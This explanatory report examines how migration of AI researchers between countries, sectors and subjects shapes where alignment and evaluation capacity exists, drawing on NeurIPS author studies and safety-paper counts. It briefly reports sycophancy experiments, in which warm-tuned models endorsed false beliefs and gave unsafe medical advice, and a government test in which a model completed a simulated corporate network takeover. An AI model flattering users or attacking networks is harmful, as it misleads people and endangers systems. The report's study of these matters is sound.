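# How the Migration of Technical Talent Shapes Where AI Alignment Capacity Exists

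## What alignment capacity is and how migration changes it

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, including research on how to do it. Evaluation is structured testing of what an AI system can do, how it behaves and whether its safeguards hold. A place's alignment capacity is its ability to do either. Part of that capacity is skilled people, so it can change when they move. Those who can align and test the most advanced systems work in few places, and many of them came there from other countries, from universities or from governments.

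AI systems are used much more widely than the people who understand them are distributed. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) attribute 64.5% of the notable AI models of 2024 to the United States and 24.2% to China. A few models underlie applications in health care, finance and education that reach billions of users, so most countries rely on systems that others built and tested. Does the concentration of specialists through migration help or hinder oversight of AI across the world, meaning checks on AI developers by bodies able to examine their systems and influence what happens to them? And if the places that specialists leave end up worse off, what could build capacity there?

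### What the work looks like

Sycophancy is a typical alignment problem. A sycophantic model flatters its users or agrees with them even when they are wrong. Developers don't ask for this, but training can produce it because the mathematical objective captures only part of what they want. If people rate a model's answers and tend to prefer those that agree with them, training on the ratings rewards agreement. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers tuned language models to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing a false belief or giving unsafe medical advice, while their scores on standard tests stayed close to those of more reliable models. Alignment researchers try to find what in the training causes such behaviour and to change it without making the model worse in other ways. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus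 on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, an agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, lists preventing and measuring sycophancy among its priorities (Casper and Mindermann, 2026).

One example of an evaluation is a test of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic, that Britain's AI Security Institute published in April 2026. The institute is an AI safety institute, a government body that studies and tests advanced AI. Its testers built a simulated corporate network. Taking it over required 32 steps, which they estimated would take a human expert 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model averaged 16. The network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the testers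 would not say whether it could break into a well-defended system.

### Five inputs

That test took more than clever staff. Alignment capacity has five inputs:

- People who can design a test, run it and judge what the result means. The British institute hired from Google DeepMind and other leading laboratories, according to CEPA's *Britain sets AI safety standards*.
- Access to the model, which comes in degrees, from sending it questions over the internet to inspecting its internal workings. Outside researchers often share a single connection with a cap on its use, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), and reach the cap before they can test thoroughly.
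- Computing power. The British testers allowed up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) for each attempt on the network, and the model was still improving at that limit. A team with a smaller budget would have seen a weaker attacker.
- Money for salaries and computing. There are things it can't realistically buy: a state-of-the-art model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, so an outside team cannot build its own copy to study.
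- Authority, meaning the power to require a company to hand over a model, or to make something happen when a test goes badly.

More of one input does not make up for the absence of another, as Britain found in September 2026. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, a later model in the same line, to a group of approved partners without first giving it to the AI Security Institute. This was the first time a company had kept a major model from the institute before launch, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The institute evidently had good enough staff and computers, since it had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. It lacked access to Mythos 5.1 and the authority to demand it, because companies had always lent it their models voluntarily. Later that month the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from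 the British testers until US officials had examined them, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*.

The Trump administration reversed that decision in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was "very confident" that the institute could test the latest models. But *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) also quotes his warning that a country reliant on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". This uncertainty affects even the best-funded government body that regularly tests frontier models. The EU's cybersecurity agency began testing the older Mythos 5 that September, after months of talks.

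A team without access to a company's own models can still work on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. If it has enough computing power, it can test these models and train its own people on them without asking permission. Casper and Mindermann estimate that such models are 3 to 12 months behind the frontier. A team that works only on them gets real practice but learns little about the model that a company is about to release.

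How much a departure matters depends on what else the country has. A country with access, computers and a legal mandate but few evaluators loses capacity when one of them leaves. A country that lacks all three loses little at first, because it could not have tested a frontier model anyway. Its longer-term loss is harder to see, because the person who left might have taught students, advised a ministry or argued for buying the computers.

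### Three movements

Discussions of AI "talent" migration conflate three things, the most familiar of which is movement between countries. *Brain drain or brain gain?* (Batista, Han and colleagues, 2025), a review of the causal evidence on skilled emigration, reports that 62% of the hundred top scorers in the entrance exams for the Indian Institutes of Technology are abroad, as are two thirds of software engineering graduates from top Canadian universities. The Canadian figure shows that rich countries lose people too.

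Specialists also move from universities and governments into companies, often without leaving their city. A professor in London who joins a company's London office does not appear in migration statistics, but her students still lose a teacher, and her new employer may keep her findings private. Others move from companies into government, as the British institute's recruitment from DeepMind shows. A person can change sector and location at once. Herbie Bradley, who helped to set up the institute, later founded a start-up in San Francisco.

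People can also change subject, moving between general AI work and alignment. An engineer in Bangalore who stops tuning advertising software and starts testing models for sycophancy adds to India's alignment capacity without relocating, while an alignment researcher there who joins a product team reduces it. The number of AI researchers in a country is therefore a poor proxy for the number of alignment researchers. A country could have a net loss of AI researchers while its small alignment community grew. Each kind of movement also needs a different remedy. Easier visas change who crosses a border, but they don't keep a professor at a university or interest an engineer in safety.

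### The vocabulary of emigration

Most of the terms come from the economics of migration. Brain drain is the loss of skilled people through emigration. Brain gain is a rise in skills at home caused by the chance to emigrate, mainly because that chance leads more people to train than to leave. Brain circulation is the movement of people and knowledge in both directions, through return, visits and remote collaboration. According to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), the British and Canadian governments are exploring staff exchanges between their institutes, which would be a small example. A country's diaspora is its people who live abroad, and here the term refers mainly to the skilled ones.

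A knowledge spillover is a benefit that one person's or organisation's knowledge brings to others who did not pay for it. Knowledge published in a paper spills over easily, but tacit knowledge does not, because people learn it by working with others and find it hard to write down. Evaluating AI models seems to require a lot of tacit knowledge. For example, Mythos Preview failed one of the AI Security Institute's simulations, which involved industrial control systems. The testers noticed that it had got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network, so the failure showed little about its skill with industrial equipment. A newcomer looking at the same scores could easily have taken the failure as evidence that the model lacked that skill.

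### Why a count of departures does not measure harm

Until the early 2000s, economists had little empirical evidence that brain drain harms the countries people leave, though they once considered the harm almost obvious. *The brain drain from developing countries*, an overview by economists in Luxembourg and Lisbon, describes the early reasoning. Taxpayers fund a graduate's schooling, but the graduate then pays taxes abroad, and hospitals, schools and reform movements at home are left short of people.

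The harm or benefit of migration to a country is the difference between how many skilled people it has and how many it would have had if nobody had been able to leave. This difference is hard to measure because the second situation, the counterfactual, is unobserved. A common statistic, the retention rate, measures only the share of people from a country, usually identified by where they earned their first degree, who later work there.

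Suppose 100 people a year train in machine learning in a country where nobody expects to work abroad. A visa scheme opens, 150 now train each year, and 40 of them leave. The country has 110 new specialists a year instead of 100. If only 120 had trained and 40 had left, it would have had 80, so the number of departures alone doesn't show whether the country gained or lost. In general, if N₀ people train without the chance to leave, N₁ train with it, and a share p of the N₁ leave, the country gains when (1 − p)N₁ is greater than N₀.

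So much depends on whether universities can take the extra students, a condition that Batista and colleagues stress. This may be hard in alignment, because foreign laboratories want to hire the same people who could supervise new researchers.

A lack of capacity can also cause emigration. Batista and colleagues give the example of poor countries that have bad health care and lose many doctors. The departures may have worsened the care, but bad conditions may equally have driven the doctors out, or political instability may have caused both. The same uncertainty applies to a country with few AI evaluators and many emigrants. If people leave because the country has no computing power and no models to test, keeping them at home would not give it an evaluation team.

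The effect of emigration also depends on whom one counts. *The brain drain from developing countries* uses a model to estimate that skilled emigration raises average income by around 5% among residents of low-income countries, and by around 35% among everyone born there, wherever they now live. The wider count makes sense for income, since emigrants benefit from what they earn, but it works less well for alignment capacity. An evaluator's career in San Francisco may be excellent for her, but it doesn't give her home government any ability to test a model unless something flows back.

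### How researchers estimate the missing comparison

Nobody can observe what would have happened without migration, so researchers look for situations that approximate it. A visa lottery is the cleanest because chance decides who gets a visa, which makes winners and losers alike on average. Later differences between the groups therefore reflect migration rather than ambition or family money. One study followed Bangladeshis who had entered a lottery to work in Malaysia. The wives of winners were 148% more likely than the wives of losers to count as head of the household.

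However, comparing lottery winners with losers measures only the effect of going. Brain gain in the narrow sense comes from the prospect of being able to go, which both groups shared before the draw. If that prospect made everyone study harder, the comparison would miss the effect.

To study this, researchers use sudden policy changes that people at home did not cause, such as a jump in US visas for Filipino nurses. In 1993, for example, the British army introduced a minimum level of education for its Nepalese Gurkha recruits, who come mainly from one ethnic group. Gurkha men responded by staying in school longer, raising their average schooling by 1.19 years by 2001, according to *The brain drain from developing countries*. Even men who never migrated did better in the labour market at home.

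A before-and-after figure proves little by itself, because schooling might have risen anyway. Researchers therefore add a group that the change did not affect and subtract its progress:

effect = (change in the affected group) − (change in the unaffected group)

If schooling rose by three years among the men a rule affected and by two among everyone else, the difference-in-differences method attributes one year of the increase to the rule. The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the rule, which is often its weak point. If a country launched a national AI programme in the same year that a foreign visa rule changed, the method could easily attribute the programme's results to the visa rule.

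A regression discontinuity compares people just above a cut-off, such as the minimum exam score for a scholarship abroad, with people just below it. This works only if applicants cannot manipulate which side they fall on. A shift-share design uses an outside shock that hits some regions harder than others because of what they were like beforehand, and compares regions by how exposed they were. Careful studies find losses from emigration as well as brain gain. One of the second kind, on Italy, found that a large (one standard deviation) rise in the emigration of young, skilled people after a recession cut the creation of new firms by 4.8%.

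It is uncertain how much of this carries over to alignment. The evidence that Batista and colleagues review covers groups such as nurses, doctors, software workers, inventors and scientists, much of it from a few large middle-income countries, and they expect the effects to vary by skill. An average effect across thousands of nurses is a weak guide for a country with a handful of alignment researchers, where one departure might close the only research group. Brain gain may also come too late. The Gurkha result covers eight years and the cross-country studies find gains within about a decade, while AI systems improve from month to month, so a country could lack evaluators when it needs them.

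## Where AI researchers study and where they work

The best data on where AI talent comes from and where it ends up cover AI researchers in general. Alignment researchers are a small part of that group, but employers will probably hire evaluators from it, so where those researchers are affects where alignment capacity could grow quickly.

Most of what we know comes from a series of studies of authors at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference that turns down most of the papers it receives. The earlier studies, of which MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) was the last, covered the conferences of 2019 and 2022. MacroPolo, a think tank, closed in 2025. Damien Ma and Binyi Yang of Carnegie China continued the series in September 2026 with the Carnegie Endowment's *Who’s Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*

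NeurIPS accepted 5,823 papers by 25,677 authors for its 2025 meeting. Ma and Yang traced about 40% of those authors, or 10,280 people according to 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), a Chinese summary of an article by Ma. Their career histories come from OpenReview, the website that handles NeurIPS submissions, where researchers enter their own details. Ma and Yang processed the histories with AI coding tools and human checks, according to Stan's *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (2026). In these studies, a researcher's origin is the country where they earned their first degree.

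### China's lead comes from people who stayed

In 2025, 41% of the researchers worked in China and 34% in the United States. In 2022 the United States had led by 46% to 27%. The gap in first degrees is much wider, with 57% earned in China and 13% in the United States.

Carnegie's two publications on the subject give different figures for the American share in 2022. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) puts it at 42%, while Ma and Yang put it at 46%, although both describe authors at the same conference. The American share has therefore fallen by either eight or twelve points since then. China overtakes the United States whichever figure is used.

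| | NeurIPS 2019 | NeurIPS 2022 | NeurIPS 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted papers | 1,428 | 2,671 | 5,823 |
| Authors with a first degree from China | 29% | 46% or 47% | 57% |
| Authors working in China | 11% | 27% or 28% | 41% |
| Authors working in the United States | 59% | 42% or 46% | 34% |
| Share of Chinese-educated authors who are in China | 37% | 57% | 69% |

China's retention rate, shown in the last row, rose from 37% to 69% in six years. It had been even lower before that. MIT Technology Review's *China’s path to AI domination has a problem* describes data on the 2018 conference in which roughly three quarters of the Chinese-educated authors worked abroad. The United States keeps 89% of its graduates, South Korea 77% and Europe 60%.

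Multiplying China's share of origins by its retention rate gives the share of all researchers who both studied and work there:

0.57 × 0.69 ≈ 0.39

That accounts for 39 of China's 41 points, so almost everyone in the sample who works in China also studied there. The others number between 70 and 200 of the 10,280 people in the sample, depending on how the percentages were rounded. This fits IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026), which reports that a recruitment drive offering special visas and research grants has had little success with foreigners.

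The same multiplication shows how China got ahead. In 2022, its 46% share of origins times its 57% retention rate gives 26%. If its share of origins had risen to 57% with retention unchanged, the result would have been 32%. So roughly half of the 13-point rise came from more Chinese graduates reaching the conference, and half from more of them staying at home. Ma and Yang think they stay because jobs in China's AI industry are easier to find and American visas are harder to get, but the data can't separate the effects of jobs and visas.

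The Economist's independent analysis of NeurIPS 2025 supports the general picture. It found that 51% of authors had started out in China, somewhat below Carnegie's 57%. According to City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*, The Economist also found that nearly 70% of those with Chinese first degrees had stayed.

### American research still depends on immigrants

The United States has the opposite make-up, as about two thirds of the researchers who work there took their first degrees abroad. Researchers who work in the United States make up 34% of the total, but those who also took their first degrees there make up only about 12% (0.13 × 0.89). In 2022, people with Chinese first degrees made up 38% of top AI researchers at American organisations, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*, and Ma and Yang report that this share has since risen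 by four points. American organisations therefore seem to employ more AI researchers with first degrees from China than from the United States, at least among those who publish at NeurIPS.

Yet a shrinking share of Chinese-educated researchers work in the United States. In 2019, 56% of the Chinese-educated authors were at American institutions. The United States now hosts 34% of all researchers in the field, and 42% of those were educated in China. This group makes up 14% of all researchers, or about a quarter of the Chinese-educated ones.

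Ma and Yang also report a net gain of 2,145 researchers for the United States and a net loss of 1,729 for China. These figures seem to be totals over whole careers rather than moves made during 2025, so someone who left Beijing for a doctorate in 2005 would count as much as someone who left last year. The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* gives the American share as 34.2%. Subtracting the 13% with American first degrees leaves 21.2% of 10,280 people, or about 2,180, which is close to the published gain.

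For every American-educated researcher in China, there are 30 Chinese-educated researchers in the United States, down from 46 in 2022. China has a large net loss of researchers, but more of them still work there than in any other country.

The American research community may have grown even as its share of NeurIPS authors fell. The conference accepted more than twice as many papers in 2025 as in 2022. If the number of authors grew at the same rate, the number working in the United States rose by at least 60%.

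### Europe, India and Singapore

Most European countries probably have a lower retention rate than Europe's 60%. If Ma and Yang treat the continent as one place, a Greek graduate who works in Zurich counts as retained, even though she left Greece. Europe became slightly more popular as a workplace between 2022 and 2025, but its two leading institutions, ETH Zurich and the University of Oxford, dropped out of the ranking of top institutions, which Peking University now leads. This may be because Europe's researchers are spread over many universities, while the leading Asian universities have grown very fast.

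India has many graduates but few top researchers. It awards more AI-relevant bachelor's degrees than the United States, according to the White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025). But its share of the NeurIPS researchers has fallen by two percentage points since 2022, and no Indian institution made the ranking in either year. Emigration partly explains this. In 2019, nearly all Indian-educated researchers at the conference worked or studied abroad. In 2022, MacroPolo found that a fifth had stayed in India. The share working in the United States has fallen since.

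Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual compilation of AI statistics, uses a broader dataset of people who write AI papers, file patents or release models and data. It counts 50,460 of them in India, second only to the United States among the countries covered, which do not include China. About 19% of the Indian group hold doctorates, compared with 42% of the American group. The low Indian share could be a result of emigration, because Indians who take a doctorate abroad and stay there are not counted in the Indian figures. The share alone therefore doesn't show that India lacks advanced training.

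Small and middle-sized countries can gather many AI researchers relative to their populations, though only a few have done so. Singapore has 109.5 AI authors and inventors per 100,000 inhabitants in Stanford HAI's data, just behind Switzerland and well above the United States' 64.8. In Carnegie's ranking, the National University of Singapore rose from 25th to 13th and Nanyang Technological University from 29th to 16th. KAIST, a technical university in South Korea, rose from 15th to third.

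### Most of those who moved have not gone back

Tensions between the United States and China led many people to expect that Chinese researchers in America would return home in large numbers. Sheehan and Zhuang checked this by going back to the 2019 study. Its sample of 675 authors included 100 with Chinese first degrees who were then at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, 10 had left for Chinese companies or universities, and 3 were in other countries.

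The sample was only 100 people, so the true figure could easily be six or seven points higher or lower. Still, a 13% loss over six years is only about 2% a year. It is also close to the historical pattern, in which around 90% of Chinese students who came for doctorates stayed long term. Sheehan told KrASIA that he found it "honestly quite surprising".

Many of the 87 moved from universities to companies. Forty-one worked for American companies by 2025, more than half of them at seven of the largest technology firms. Another 40 were professors, and six were finishing doctorates or had postdoctoral posts.

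A study of one Chinese company seems to contradict these findings. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) draws on OpenAlex, a catalogue of research that includes authors' institutions, to examine the people credited on five DeepSeek papers. In June 2026 the Hoover Institution and Stanford published an update by the same two researchers, covering 356 contributors to seven papers. Johnston and Zegart could identify institutions for 271 of them, of whom 145 (53.5%) had spent their entire recorded careers at Chinese ones. Among those who had worked or studied in more than one country, 70.3% ended up in China. Johnston and Zegart conclude that American institutions "train researchers who leave".

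This conclusion is weak because everyone in the sample had written a paper for a Chinese company. A Chinese student who took a doctorate at Stanford and then joined Google could not have appeared in it. Measuring how many people leave the United States requires starting with people who are there and following them over time, as Sheehan and Zhuang did. The 70% and 10% figures measure different things, so both can be right.

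DeepSeek built models close to the frontier largely with people trained at home. More than half of its authors had, as far as the records show, never worked or studied outside China. Foreign experience seems more common at the centre of the company, where only ten of the 31 people who contributed to all seven papers have no known experience abroad.

Both DeepSeek studies have weaknesses that could bias their estimates of researchers' foreign experience, some downward and others upward. The author lists include people who are not researchers. One of the papers credits 30 people for labelling data and 17 for business and compliance work, and such staff are probably less likely to have studied abroad. The 2025 study also lists DeepSeek authors whose current employers include Boston Children's Hospital and the drug company Otsuka. OpenAlex has probably merged some people who share a name, which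 would credit DeepSeek authors with foreign jobs they never held.

### Why arrivals can collapse while the total barely changes

Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year. For every 100 who moved there in 2017, about 55 did in 2024 and 11 in 2025, so about half of the decline happened in a single year.

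This is compatible with 87 of 100 researchers staying, because the number of researchers in a country is a stock and the number of arrivals is a flow:

researchers next year = researchers this year + arrivals − departures

If a country has 1,000 foreign researchers and 2.3% leave each year, the rate that Sheehan and Zhuang's result implies, 100 arrivals a year would bring the total to about 1,370 after five years. If arrivals fell by 89%, to 11 a year, the total would be about 940, or 430 lower. A survey of who works there would show only the small drop from 1,000 to 940, although the country had almost stopped attracting foreign researchers.

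Stanford HAI counts 220,520 AI authors and inventors in the United States in 2025. Net arrivals (arrivals minus departures) fell from a peak of 324.6 in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025. These figures are twelve-month rolling averages and appear to be monthly, which would make the net gain about 3,900 people a year at the peak and 312 in 2025. Even the peak annual gain would be less than 2% of the 2025 total. India had the largest net outflow, about 200 people in 2025, and Britain had a net gain of about 60.

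The 89% figure is uncertain for two reasons. First, the data come from Zeki, a company whose records cover around 800,000 people in 115 countries but not China, according to Tech.co's *US Is Starting to Suffer AI Talent Brain Drain*. They may therefore miss many of the people who move from China to the United States, historically the most important route. Second, Zeki identifies people by their public work, so it might not count someone who moved in 2025 but had not yet published from a new address. The figure for the latest year could therefore be too low, which makes the sudden drop at the end less certain than the long decline before it.

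Carnegie's results also suggest that fewer people are arriving in the United States, since more Chinese graduates stay in China from the start. Together, the studies suggest that the American research community keeps most of its members but recruits fewer new ones, so its share of the field can fall for years even if no one leaves.

### What conference data miss

The most serious gap in the NeurIPS data is unpublished work. Companies produced 87 of the 95 notable AI models of 2025 in Stanford HAI's count, and universities produced one on their own. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose basic facts about how they train their largest models. An engineer who trains or tests such a model may publish nothing for years and drop out of the data without changing jobs. Google ranked first among institutions in 2022 but had lost that place by 2025. The change may reflect both real growth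 at Chinese universities and less publishing by American companies. If American companies are publishing less, the American share of 34% is too low as a measure of who works on advanced AI.

The Economist found that 15% of the people credited on OpenAI's GPT-5 had at least one degree from a Chinese university, 凤凰网 reports. The share among NeurIPS authors in the United States is about 42%. But half of the people on a leaked list of the first members of Meta's superintelligence laboratory came from China. Conference authors are evidently a poor guide to the staff of any one laboratory. This matters a good deal for alignment capacity because the people with the most practice at testing unreleased models work inside these companies.

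Conference data also lag behind changes in migration. A student who starts a doctorate in the United States may take several years to get a paper into NeurIPS, so the 2025 conference largely reflects decisions from around 2020. If a change in visa rules kept students away in 2025, its full effect on the conference might not appear until about 2030.

The first degree is a rough proxy for origin. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li grew up in Sichuan but earned her first degree at Princeton, so this measure counts her as American. Misclassifying a few people hardly affects China's total, but it could badly distort the figures for a small country whose best students go abroad for their first degree. The measure would not count those students as the country's researchers, so its retention rate could look healthy even if most of its talent was elsewhere.

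Estimates of the field's size depend on who is counted. Digital Science, a research-data company, counts 14,000 active AI researchers in the United States and 51,000 in China. Stanford HAI's American total is more than fifteen times Digital Science's because it includes developers and inventors. Stanford HAI says the United States has more AI talent than any other country, but its data leave out China, the only plausible rival.

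None of these sources sorts people by whether they work on alignment. Ma and Yang say the authors they study work on a broad range of technical problems, such as making models more capable, cheaper to run or easier to adapt.

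## Where alignment researchers work

Alignment researchers are not necessarily in the same places as AI researchers in general. Two counts give a rough idea of where they work. *AI safety*, from the Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, counts published papers. Its definition of safety covers far more than alignment and evaluation. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a post on the online forum LessWrong, counts people, but only at organisations that work openly on AI safety. The United States is prominent in both. China ranks second for papers, with authors on 12% of them, but the LessWrong post's list of technical safety organisations includes only one Chinese group, which has ten of the 604 staff.

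### Counting papers

ETO's data cover English-language papers from 2019 to 2024. American authors contributed to 11,829 of them, or 21%, which implies a total of about 56,000.

| Country | Safety papers | Growth, 2019–2024 | Share of all safety papers | Share of highly cited papers | Highly cited papers per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 66% | 21% | 30% | 13.9 |
| China | 6,772 | 365% | 12% | 16% | 13.5 |
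| Germany | 2,588 | 139% | 5% | 5% | 10.2 |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 119% | 4% | 6% | 12.7 |
| India | 2,327 | 1,481% | 4% | 2% | 4.3 |
| Canada | 1,486 | 137% | 3% | 4% | 14.1 |
| Australia | 1,186 | 177% | 2% | 4% | 19.4 |

The United States still publishes the most, but its output grew the slowest of any country in the table. India's output rose almost sixteenfold.

These are the countries where the authors work. According to ETO's *Documentation*, a paper counts for a country if at least one author lists an employer there, so a paper by a Chinese researcher at Stanford adds to the American total. A paper by one author in Beijing and three in Boston counts once for China and once for the United States.

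Paper databases have no standard category for safety research, so ETO trained a classifier to find it. ETO's *How we define AI safety tools* describes the steps. Staff first labelled a sample of papers by hand, using a written definition. ETO then assembled simple rules, many based on keywords, for guessing whether a paper was about safety, and kept those whose guesses were right at least 74% of the time. It used these rules to label more papers and trained the classifier on the result. Some of the 56,000 papers are certainly false positives, and ETO calls its numbers estimates.

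ETO's definition of safety research matters more than the classifier's mistakes. It covers work on making AI systems do their intended job in real conditions with few harmful side effects. That includes alignment with human intentions and the monitoring of AI systems, but also explainability, bias, human-computer interaction and robustness to noisy data. A study of why a hospital's scan-reading software fails on images from a different scanner would qualify. Its author might be a good recruit for an evaluation team, but may never have tested a language model. The definition excludes most research on public policy and most work on privacy.

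### Whose papers other researchers cite

ETO also reports each country's share of highly cited papers, the 10% with the most citations in each year. The American share of these papers is 1.4 times the American share of all safety papers, and the ratio is 1.3 for China and 0.5 for India. These ratios are imprecise because ETO rounds its percentages, so the last column of the table is calculated from the numbers of papers. About 14% of papers from the United States and from China are highly cited, compared with 10% in the field as a whole and 4% in India.

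Influence, measured by citations, is more concentrated than output. The United States and China together account for at most 33% of safety papers and at most 46% of the highly cited ones. The true figures are lower because joint papers are counted for both countries. A few small countries also have a high proportion of highly cited papers. Singapore is not among the ten countries with the most safety papers, so it published no more than Japan's 931. Of these, 165 are highly cited, or at least 17%.

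China looks weaker on average citations, with 36 per paper against 48 for the United States, partly because a larger share of its papers are recent and have had less time to gather citations. ETO picks the highly cited papers separately for each year, which removes most of that effect. India's papers are even more recent on average, but they also do badly on the year-by-year measure, so age can't fully explain their low citation counts.

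A high ratio of highly cited papers doesn't show that a country can align or test advanced models. Researchers cite work they have heard of, which favours famous universities and people with many collaborators. A paper on why image classifiers fail in fog could be cited hundreds of times without helping anyone test a frontier model. The ratio also doesn't measure where authors were educated. About two fifths of the NeurIPS authors working in the United States earned their first degrees in China, so many of the "American" safety papers probably have Chinese-educated authors.

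The figures are also hard to compare over time. In ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, which covers 2018 to 2023, American authors contributed to 30% of safety papers and 44% of the highly cited ones. In the newer edition, those shares are 21% and 30%. Most of the fall is probably due to changes in ETO's records of authors' employers, which ETO improved between the two editions, according to its *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*. The number of American papers also fell, from roughly 13,500 (30% of about 45,000) to 11,829. It should have risen, because the newer edition replaces 2018 with 2024 and American output was growing.

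The older figures are still useful for comparing safety with the rest of AI. ETO's *The state of global AI research* found Chinese authors on 31% of highly cited papers in AI as a whole and American authors on 36%. In safety, the shares were 18% and 44%. Using general AI talent to estimate alignment capacity would therefore give too high an estimate for China and too low a one for the United States, at least judging by research in English.

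### Counting people at safety organisations

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that the field has about 600 full-time technical workers and 500 non-technical ones, who work on subjects such as policy and advocacy. Its author searched for organisations with Google and Gemini Deep Research, an AI research tool, then estimated how many people work at each. The author says in the comments that the estimates draw on team pages, LinkedIn and published work, and that the final number is "an intuitive guess".

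Ten organisations account for 287 of the 604 technical staff, or nearly half. One of them is MATS, a fellowship that trains people to do AI safety research. This table lists the location of each organisation's main office.

| Organisation | What it is | Main location | Technical safety staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | Government testing body | London | 50 |
| Anthropic | Frontier laboratory | San Francisco | 40 |
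| METR | Non-profit evaluator | Berkeley | 31 |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier laboratory | London | 30 |
| Apart Research | Research network | Mostly online | 30 |
| Goodfire | Interpretability company | San Francisco | 29 |
| MATS | Training programme | Berkeley | 20 |
| Stanford Center for AI Safety | University centre | Stanford | 20 |
| Apollo Research | Evaluator | London | 19 |
| Constellation | Research centre | Berkeley | 18 |

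Six of the ten, with 158 staff, are based in the San Francisco Bay Area, and three, with 99, in London. This split is approximate because companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind employ people in both places, but nearly all of the largest safety teams on the list are in one or the other. Most of the smaller entries are also American or British, including groups at MIT, New York University and Cambridge. No Indian university is on the list, although India is fifth in ETO's count of papers.

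The total is almost certainly too low. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI said the centre had about 18 technical safety staff, but only ten were listed. The researcher added that many academics work on safety outside organisations that use the label. The Technical University of Munich, for example, published 340 safety papers by ETO's definition but is missing from the list.

The list may undercount staff at frontier laboratories most seriously. It gives Anthropic 40 technical safety staff, Google DeepMind 30 and OpenAI 15, but one commenter thought that Google DeepMind's team had more than 40. The author tried to include only teams that work full-time on safety, and acknowledged that this leaves out a potentially large number of people who spend some of their time on it. For example, the list would exclude an engineer who splits the week between training a model and testing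 its safeguards.

The analysis also estimates that technical staff numbers grew by 21% a year, but this figure is unreliable. The author assumed that every organisation had always been as large as it was in 2025, so Google DeepMind's 30 safety staff are counted from 2010 onwards. This makes the early field look too big and its growth too slow.

### Safety research outside the safety organisations

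A more recent count, *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, shows how much a list of organisations can miss. It covers all 55,794 papers that three leading machine-learning conferences accepted between 2019 and mid-2026. A language model classified each paper by its title and abstract, and labelled 2,328 as being about the safety of advanced AI. Fairness, general explainability and truthfulness were separate categories, so this definition is much closer to alignment than ETO's. Safety papers rose from 0.3% of accepted papers in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026.

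The study then searched the safety papers for links to a list of known safety organisations, training programmes and funders. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had such a link, compared with only 150 of 954 (16%) in 2026. The safety organisations publish more each year, but output from researchers elsewhere has grown much faster. A map of Berkeley and London offices therefore leaves out most of the people who now publish on alignment at these conferences.

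The study has no breakdown by country, so it is unclear where those people work. It also relies on a hand-picked list of organisations, so an author at an unlisted Chinese or Indian safety group would count as an outsider. By the study's own estimate, its search missed about 10% of affiliations with the listed organisations, but that would hardly change the result.

The conference data add one important location, the Montreal AI research institute Mila. It led 46 of the safety papers, compared with 48 for MATS and 42 for Google DeepMind. Mila's count is generous because the classifier credited it with papers that its members had only mentored. Even so, its absence from the field growth analysis is odd. Google DeepMind has the most papers with at least one author from the organisation (107), followed by OpenAI (74) and Anthropic (51).

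Funding for this research seems more concentrated than authorship. Authors credited Open Philanthropy, an American funder, in 120 papers and the next most credited philanthropic funder, the Long-Term Future Fund, in ten.

Conference papers reflect alignment research better than evaluation research. Only 55 of the 2,328 papers are about tests for dangerous capabilities, and nine are about AI control, which studies how to use a model safely even if it is trying to cause harm. Much of the work on both topics appears in company reports, government publications and blog posts.

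### How much safety research China does

ETO's data suggest that China has a large safety research community. Carnegie Mellon published the most safety papers, with 646, followed by Tsinghua University with 588 and the Chinese Academy of Sciences with 494. Tsinghua led in highly cited papers, with 145 to Carnegie Mellon's 126. Among Chinese companies, Tencent published 162 safety papers, Alibaba 125 and Baidu 76, compared with 124 from Meta.

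The field growth analysis lists one Chinese technical group, Yaodong Yang's at Peking University, with ten people. It omits Tsinghua and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The Chinese organizations on its non-technical list are the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, the China AI Safety and Development Association and Concordia AI, with 23 people between them. The researcher from the Center for Human-Compatible AI singled out Chinese groups as notably missing, including some that explicitly call their work AI safety. One example was a Beijing group that studies safety and "superalignment", the alignment of systems more capable than people.

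Part of the gap comes from differing definitions. Many of Tsinghua's 588 papers, and many of Carnegie Mellon's, may be about robustness or explainability rather than alignment. But ETO probably undercounts China's papers, because it includes only those with an English title or abstract. ETO says that Chinese policies have made it difficult to obtain data on publications in Chinese. China must have well over ten alignment researchers and could have hundreds, but we can't determine the number from either count.

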